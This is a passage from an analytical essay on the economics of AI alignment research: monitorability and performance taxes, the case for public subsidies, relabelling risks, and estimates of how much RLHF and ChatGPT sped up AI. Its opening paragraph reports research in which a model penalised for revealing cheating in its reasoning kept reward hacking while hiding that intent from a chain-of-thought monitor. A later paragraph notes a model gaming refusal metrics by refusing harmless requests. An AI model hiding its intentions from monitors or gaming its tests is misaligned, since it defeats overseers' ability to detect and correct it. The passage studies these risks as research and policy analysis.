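OpenAI's own researchers had described the difficulty in 2025. Bowen Baker and colleagues found that a monitor that read a model's reasoning was far better at catching it cheating on programming tasks than one that saw only its actions. They then penalised the model whenever its reasoning revealed an intention to cheat. A little of this training made the model more capable and better behaved. With more, it kept cheating but no longer revealed the intention in its reasoning. They suggested that developers might have to accept a "monitorability tax" by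 not training the reasoning to look good, even though such training can improve the model.

That experiment gives evidence for both sides of the dispute about negative alignment taxes. Light training on the monitor's verdicts had a negative tax, and anyone who stopped there could have cited it as a success. But part of the benefit came from making the monitor less reliable, and heavier training destroyed its reliability.

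Readable reasoning can create a similar disadvantage by making a model less efficient. If a model needs 1,000 tokens to reason in plain English but only 600 in a compressed style that people can't follow, keeping the reasoning readable takes about 67% more computation. Leike would count this as a performance tax of 67%. Customers who see only the answer get the same product more slowly or at a higher price. Unless a regulator or a cautious buyer insists on readable reasoning, a company in a close race has a reason to give it up. In Astra's case, though, keeping the reasoning readable might have cost OpenAI little.

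### Why subsidise research that pays for itself?

AE Studio wants the government to subsidise alignment research, and it also says this research helps companies compete. If that is true, companies already have a reason to pay for the research, and it isn't obvious why taxpayers should.

One reply is that the costs come early, as they did with solar power, AE Studio's comparison. Suppose a research programme costs $100 million today and will return $150 million in ten years. A company that demands 10% a year on its investments values that return at about $58 million now and turns the programme down. A government that needs only 3% a year values it at about $112 million and might sensibly pay. Delaney and colleagues expect companies to avoid feedback methods that need years of development, which is an example of the same problem.

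Another reply is that competitors share the benefits. Say a project costs $10 million and would be worth $4 million to each of five companies. Together they would gain $20 million, but no single company will pay $10 million to get $4 million. RLHF is partly like this, since companies that paid nothing towards the early research could later build products with it.

Both replies are economically sound, but they apply equally to a better chip or a faster training algorithm. They are reasons for a government to fund research in general, but not to favour alignment over other work that makes AI more capable.

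The argument for government funding is that a safer system also protects people who neither built nor bought it. If an AI system helped somebody start a pandemic, most of the victims would not be customers of the company that made it, so the company has some reason to prevent the disaster, but too little. Stuart Russell, a professor of computer science, takes a strong form of this view. Transformer reports that he thinks aligned AI is possible but won't come without regulation, because companies would have to make their systems "millions of times safer" to bring the risk down to levels that people accept from nuclear reactors. On this argument, the government should pay for the protection whether or not a technique also improves the product.

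A company can also take the money without doing any more alignment work. Suppose it already plans to spend $50 million on human feedback, and the government gives it $20 million for that purpose. It can still spend $50 million on feedback and use the $20 million it saves to buy more chips. The grant would be recorded as alignment funding, but it would in effect have paid for capability. This danger is greatest for the research AE Studio finds most attractive, because the more profitable a technique is, the more likely the company was to develop it anyway.

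### Relabelling

Companies could also describe ordinary capability work as alignment to qualify for a subsidy. Ren and colleagues think researchers already do something similar when they apply for grants. They add that much research counts as safety work only because a safety team or a well-known safety researcher produced it, and that some of it is "one reframing and a new author list away" from an ordinary capability paper. A subsidy would give many more people a reason to relabel their work.

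Officials would need a way to tell the difference, and the obvious measures are easy to exploit. Paying for higher MT-Bench scores would mostly reward larger models. A company paid for refusals could collect the money by making its model refuse harmless requests too. A program that called everything unsafe would get a respectable official score on R-Judge.

A better rule would compare two versions of the same model, one with the new technique and one without, and pay only for the improvement in safety. It would use several tests, including one for over-refusal, and the government would keep some of them secret. Ren and colleagues recommend reporting how closely each new safety test correlates with capability, which would help officials choose the tests. A technique that also improved the product could still qualify, but the company's reward for improving the product would come from customers.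 The rule would work best for faults that a test can reveal, and less well for research whose value may not appear for ten years.

The government could support long-term research in areas that companies have little reason to enter. Delaney and colleagues named model organisms, the safety of interacting systems and safety by design as areas that may progress slowly without outside money. The British government has committed £59 million to a programme that tries to build AI systems with mathematical proofs that their risk is below a set limit, which is one approach to safety by design. Delaney and colleagues also thought safety evaluations were worth supporting from outside, even though companies do many themselves, because a company may prefer tests that its own models will pass.

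Neglect alone is not enough reason to fund a research area. Companies may avoid an area because it is unprofitable or because it is unlikely to work, and Delaney and colleagues deliberately took no position on which areas were most promising.

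## How much has safety research sped up AI development?

The most detailed public attempt to measure spillover is probably in the comments under Christiano's January 2023 post on RLHF. Habryka thought ChatGPT had brought powerful AI forward by 8 to 16 weeks. Christiano estimated 1 to 4 weeks for its release and a few days for his own work at OpenAI. Both said they were guessing, but they gave enough of their reasoning to show where they disagreed.

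### The $10 billion

Habryka first guessed that ChatGPT was equivalent to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI, and that RLHF was responsible for at least half of ChatGPT's impact. Christiano called the $10 billion "totally unreasonable" and asked how large total AI investment was and how much it might vary. Habryka replied with rough estimates that included both startup funding and internal spending at companies such as Google and Microsoft.

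| Step | Low estimate of investment | High estimate of investment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All investment in AI in 2023 | $200 billion | $500 billion |
| Variation between years (50% of the total) | $100 billion | $250 billion |
| Part of the variation that depends on products (50%) | $50 billion | $125 billion |
| $10 billion as a share of that part | 20% | 8% |
| $10 billion as a share of all investment | 5% | 2% |

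Habryka thought that ChatGPT, as the biggest AI product in years, could reasonably account for 8–20% of the product-related variation, and that even 40% would not be crazy. He raised his estimate of its impact by half when UBS estimated that it had 100 million users, though the UBS figure may have been far too high.

Christiano had assumed a much narrower definition of AI investment. Once he saw the totals, he said he would probably agree that ChatGPT had increased investment by 2–5%. He also pointed out a statistical mistake, and correcting it strengthens Habryka's case. When independent causes combine, their variances add up, and a variance is the square of a typical effect. If investment typically varies by $100 billion, 100 independent causes worth $10 billion each could explain that variation, because 100 × 10² = 100². Treating the table's $50 billion and $125 billion as typical variations,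 ChatGPT needed to explain only 4% or 0.6% of the product-related variance.

Another participant doubted the totals. If a large technology company spent $50 billion a year on AI, with $300,000 for each employee's salary and twice that for equipment, it would have about 55,000 people working on AI. Such companies employed only 100,000 to 200,000 people in total. The participant guessed that the major companies would spend about $50 billion between them. Adding Habryka's $100 billion for startups brings the total to $150 billion, so an extra $10 billion would be nearly 7%. The smaller total strengthens Habryka's case, unless it is also a reason to lower the $10 billion.

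### From dollars to weeks

By this point the two men roughly agreed about the money, but they still disagreed about how much time it bought. Christiano guessed that 2–5% more investment would bring powerful AI forward by one or two weeks, or by less than a week if the increase lasted only a year. He didn't show a calculation, but a simple model gives answers of about the same size. Suppose investment doubles every year and powerful AI arrives when yearly investment reaches some fixed level. If x is a lasting proportional increase in investment, then

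weeks gained = 52 × ln(1 + x) / ln 2

A 2% increase gains about 1.5 weeks, and a 5% increase gains about 3.7 weeks. If investment grew more slowly, the same increase would gain more time, because ordinary growth would take longer to match it. It would gain less if progress also depended on things money can't buy quickly, such as experienced researchers.

Habryka thought the money that followed ChatGPT was unusually harmful because a good part of it would go directly towards AGI. Most AI spending pays for applications, and he had earlier guessed that a dollar spent on those speeds up AGI only a tenth as much as a dollar spent on AGI research. He therefore multiplied the effect by 3 to 5, though he was very uncertain. This raises Christiano's estimate of one or two weeks to between 3 and 10 weeks. Habryka reached 8 to 16 weeks by also assuming that the extra investment would lead to further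 investment, and allowing for a small chance that ChatGPT had enormously changed the race between companies.

The multiplier accounts for most of the gap between Christiano's and Habryka's estimates. Using the middle of each range, multiplying Christiano's 1.5 weeks by 4 gives 6 weeks, and Habryka's other two adjustments double that to 12. Without the multiplier, those two adjustments would give 3 weeks, which is within Christiano's range for the release of ChatGPT.

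There is some evidence for a multiplier above 1. City AM's *Google boss Pichai admits OpenAI won the first round* cites a New York Times report that Google's management declared a "code red" after ChatGPT appeared, and that its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, moved several teams to speed up AI development. Moving staff from other projects to AI can speed it up without the company spending more. But a report about one company isn't enough to tell whether the multiplier for the whole industry is 1.5 or 5.

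### Three estimates of different things

The estimates in weeks and in days are hard to compare because they are for different things. Habryka estimated that ChatGPT as a whole sped up AI development by 8 to 16 weeks. If RLHF deserves at least half the credit, as he thought, its share is at least 4 to 8 weeks.

Christiano's estimate of 1 to 4 weeks is the delay he would have expected if OpenAI had not released ChatGPT. He thought ChatGPT had such an impact because people badly underestimated what language models could already do, and that they would have found out by the release of GPT-4 at the latest. He therefore thought it made more sense to ask how much money came earlier because of ChatGPT, and how much earlier, than to treat the whole $10 billion as new.

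His figure of a few days covers only his own work between 2017 and 2020, including RLHF and early language model training. He made the "wild" guess that he had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent in that period. Over four years, 0.3% comes to about 4.4 days. This estimate is compatible with Habryka's, since many other people worked on RLHF and turned it into a product.

None of these figures is an estimate for safety research as a whole. An estimate for RLHF alone would be the product of three numbers: how much ChatGPT sped up AI development, the share of that speedup due to RLHF, and the fraction of RLHF's contribution that others would not soon have supplied. With Habryka's middle figure of 12 weeks for ChatGPT and an assumed RLHF share of one half, the result is 6 weeks if nobody else would have developed anything similar, and 1.5 weeks if others would soon have supplied three-quarters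 of the benefit.

Christiano also thought the better argument that safety-minded people had done harm was that some of them had helped to train language models, and he suggested that RLHF might be the wrong thing to focus on. Counting the products that use safety techniques would miss the effect of this training work, because a researcher who joins a company out of concern about AI risk may spend most of their time making its models larger or better.

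### What later investment shows

Investment has since grown far beyond the sums in the 2023 exchange. PPC Land reported in April 2026 that Google's yearly capital spending had risen from $30 billion to about $180 billion. That increase at one company is about 15 times the industry-wide investment that Habryka credited to ChatGPT.

This supports the critics' general claim that useful AI attracts a lot of money, but it doesn't show who was right about ChatGPT. Christiano also expected people to notice what language models could do, only a little later, so both sides expected a boom but disagreed about when it would have started without ChatGPT. By 2026 Google also had newer reasons to spend. Pichai attributed the spending to demand that Google could not meet.

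Pichai has given more direct evidence about timing. According to NDTV's *We Were Working On Chatbot Too*, he said in October 2025 that Google would probably have launched its own chatbot "maybe a few months down the line". If ChatGPT moved the entire boom forward by four months, or about 17 weeks, that is slightly more than Habryka's highest figure, so the remark does not clearly support Christiano. The true effect should be smaller, because OpenAI was going to release GPT-4 anyway and much of the research would not have waited for a chatbot.

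Pichai also had an obvious interest in saying that Google was close behind. In the same talk he said that when ChatGPT launched he knew "the window had shifted", which suggests that ChatGPT's success made it easier for Google to release a product with faults. Without it, Google might have waited longer. He told his 2026 interviewers that the internal version of Google's chatbot LaMDA had been "a lot more toxic". This fits Habryka's account of what was holding companies back, since he thought RLHF contributed better control of offensive answers.

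Extra investment may also speed up AI less now than it did in 2023. Pichai said that manufacturers could not quickly expand the supply of memory, and that the number of silicon wafers going into production was an even more basic limit. When every company is bidding for the same chips, an extra $10 billion may mostly raise their price. It was also a much larger share of total investment in 2023, so a safety technique that attracted that much in 2026 would probably speed up AI less than one that did so in 2023.

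### Later candidates for spillover

Christiano argued that people should expect spillover from safety research to be a small part of AI progress unless the details of a case show otherwise. Safety researchers are a small fraction of the field, they aren't trying to speed it up, and adding people to a problem brings diminishing returns. This is a sensible starting point for a typical project, but researchers also need to look for exceptions. If 99 projects each bring powerful AI forward by an hour and one brings it forward by eight weeks, that one project accounts for more than 90% of the total.

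Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, clearly came out of safety work. A model criticises and revises its own answers according to written principles, and AI feedback then replaces much of the human feedback in training. *Capabilities ∩ alignment research* credits the method with making models safer, and asks what it would take to extend it to the general quality of their answers.

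According to *DeepSeek V3*, a technical primer on the Chinese company's model, DeepSeek used the constitutional AI approach for general tasks where answers are hard to verify, with the model's own votes as feedback. A program can check a sum but can't easily check whether an essay is good, so developers need another source of reward for such tasks. It is unclear how much this feedback improved the model. The primer credits the model's large gains in mathematics and coding to a different step, training on reasoning examples from R1.

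Companies would probably have started using AI feedback without Anthropic, perhaps within a year. Human comparisons are slow and expensive, so asking a capable model to make them is a fairly obvious way to save money. By 2023 researchers were routinely using GPT-4 to judge other models' answers, although they could have taken the idea from Anthropic.

DeepSeek's R1 matched o1 without process supervision, so the industry as a whole may have gained little time from the method, even if OpenAI used it for o1. It would be a serious case of spillover if reasoning models depended on it.

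Much interpretability research comes from people who want to detect deception or other hidden faults in a model. It could also help engineers find out why a model fails at a task and then change the model's design or training data. *Capabilities ∩ alignment research* lists debugging as one use, and Altman made a similar claim, but neither reported a measured gain.

To show that interpretability research has sped up AI development, a company would have to identify a change its engineers made because of an interpretability finding, then estimate how long trial and error would have taken to produce the same improvement. Engineers can improve a model without understanding why a change works, so the finding may often save less time than it appears to. Interpretability has plausibly sped up development, but current evidence doesn't support an estimate of how many weeks it has saved.

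### Withholding results and choosing projects

Researchers who fear spillover can keep some findings private. For example, they could share dual-use results only with groups working to reduce AI risk, perhaps through national AI safety institutes. This could delay spillover when a finding is surprising and hard to rediscover, but it also prevents safety researchers outside those groups from checking the work or building on it.

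Secrecy does little good if the researchers work for the company most likely to use the result. RLHF also shows that publication may matter less than a successful product in spreading a method. By Habryka's account, most of OpenAI's rivals still had not adopted RLHF more than five years after it was published, while ChatGPT got Google's attention within weeks. Christiano thought it "unrealistic and deeply unstable" to hope that nobody would use RLHF because nobody had thought of it.

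A funder can instead favour work that helps safety more than capability. In *AI alignment topics*, Christiano offered money for research that "advances AI alignment more than it advances AI in general". He wanted the research to address irreversible effects on society's future rather than short-term problems, and expected to support topics outside the usual machine learning approaches, or researchers with unusual backgrounds. Companies are less likely to do such work themselves, so a grant adds more research that would not otherwise have happened.

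Funders have to predict a project's effects on both safety and capability before the research exists, which is difficult. Highly theoretical work looks harmless partly because nobody can use it yet. It may turn out to be irrelevant, or it may solve the last problem that keeps a nearly finished dangerous system from being profitable. The ratio of safety progress to capability progress also doesn't show the size of either effect. A project that gains one month of safety progress for 0.1 months of capability progress has a better ratio than one that gains 12 months for 3, but the larger project may be worth much more if a lot of safety work remains.

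### Measuring the leak

Ren and colleagues want researchers to report how closely new safety tests correlate with capability. Kapelko (2026), in *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race*, would use such correlations to decide which projects get funding. A voluntary regulator would arrange deals between AI companies to share computing power and data. It would charge the companies a "Pigouvian" fee, equal to the harm each deal does to everyone else by speeding up the race, and spend the proceeds only on alignment research projects whose capability correlation is below a set limit.

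In Kapelko's model, a share ρ of the money leaks into capability and the rest improves safety. The fund can finish the necessary safety work in time only if

ρ < A / (A + B)

A is larger when safety funding is more effective and when the leading developer is further from deploying a dangerous system. B is larger when more safety work remains and when leaked research speeds up capability more. If A is 3 and B is 1, the limit is 75%. If A falls to 1 as the leading developer gets closer to deployment, the limit drops to 50%, so a portfolio with 60% leakage would pass at first but fail later. This fits Christiano's view that delay is more valuable when systems are nearly dangerous.

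Above the limit, no amount of money helps. In a stricter version of the model, where safety builds up gradually, any leakage at all can make a very large fund counterproductive. At that scale, quadrupling the money roughly halves the time needed for the safety work but cuts the time until deployment to about a quarter.

The calculation treats a correlation as a share of a budget, which it isn't. Ren and colleagues' correlations compare different models, so they don't show whether a particular project adds to capability. Some are also negative, which a share can't be. Even comparing the same model with and without a technique would miss a discovery that another team uses three years later.

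Kapelko concedes that there is still no accepted way to tell which interpretability research favours safety, and that some leakage may be impossible to remove. Kapelko argues that funders today don't measure leakage, so a crude filter can hardly do worse. That would be a good argument for adding the filter to an existing charity, but it is a weaker one for the whole scheme, because the regulator also helps companies make cooperation deals, which speed up AI whether or not the filter works.

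### Dual-use statements

*Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) makes a much less demanding proposal, that technical alignment papers include a short assessment of whether the technique would help irresponsible or malicious people misuse AI. Researchers could add a paragraph on whether the technique is likely to speed up AI in general. The paper also calls for research on "worst-case AI safety", meaning ways to prevent an AI takeover that don't give people finer control over what AI systems do. That definition excludes RLHF and much other commercially useful work, and AE Studio would reply that companies have little reason to adopt what remains.

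A written assessment might make researchers consider whether their work advances capability before they publish it. But they would be judging their own work, and admitting a benefit to capability would do them little harm in a field that rewards it. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues offered such a benefit as a reason to do the research.
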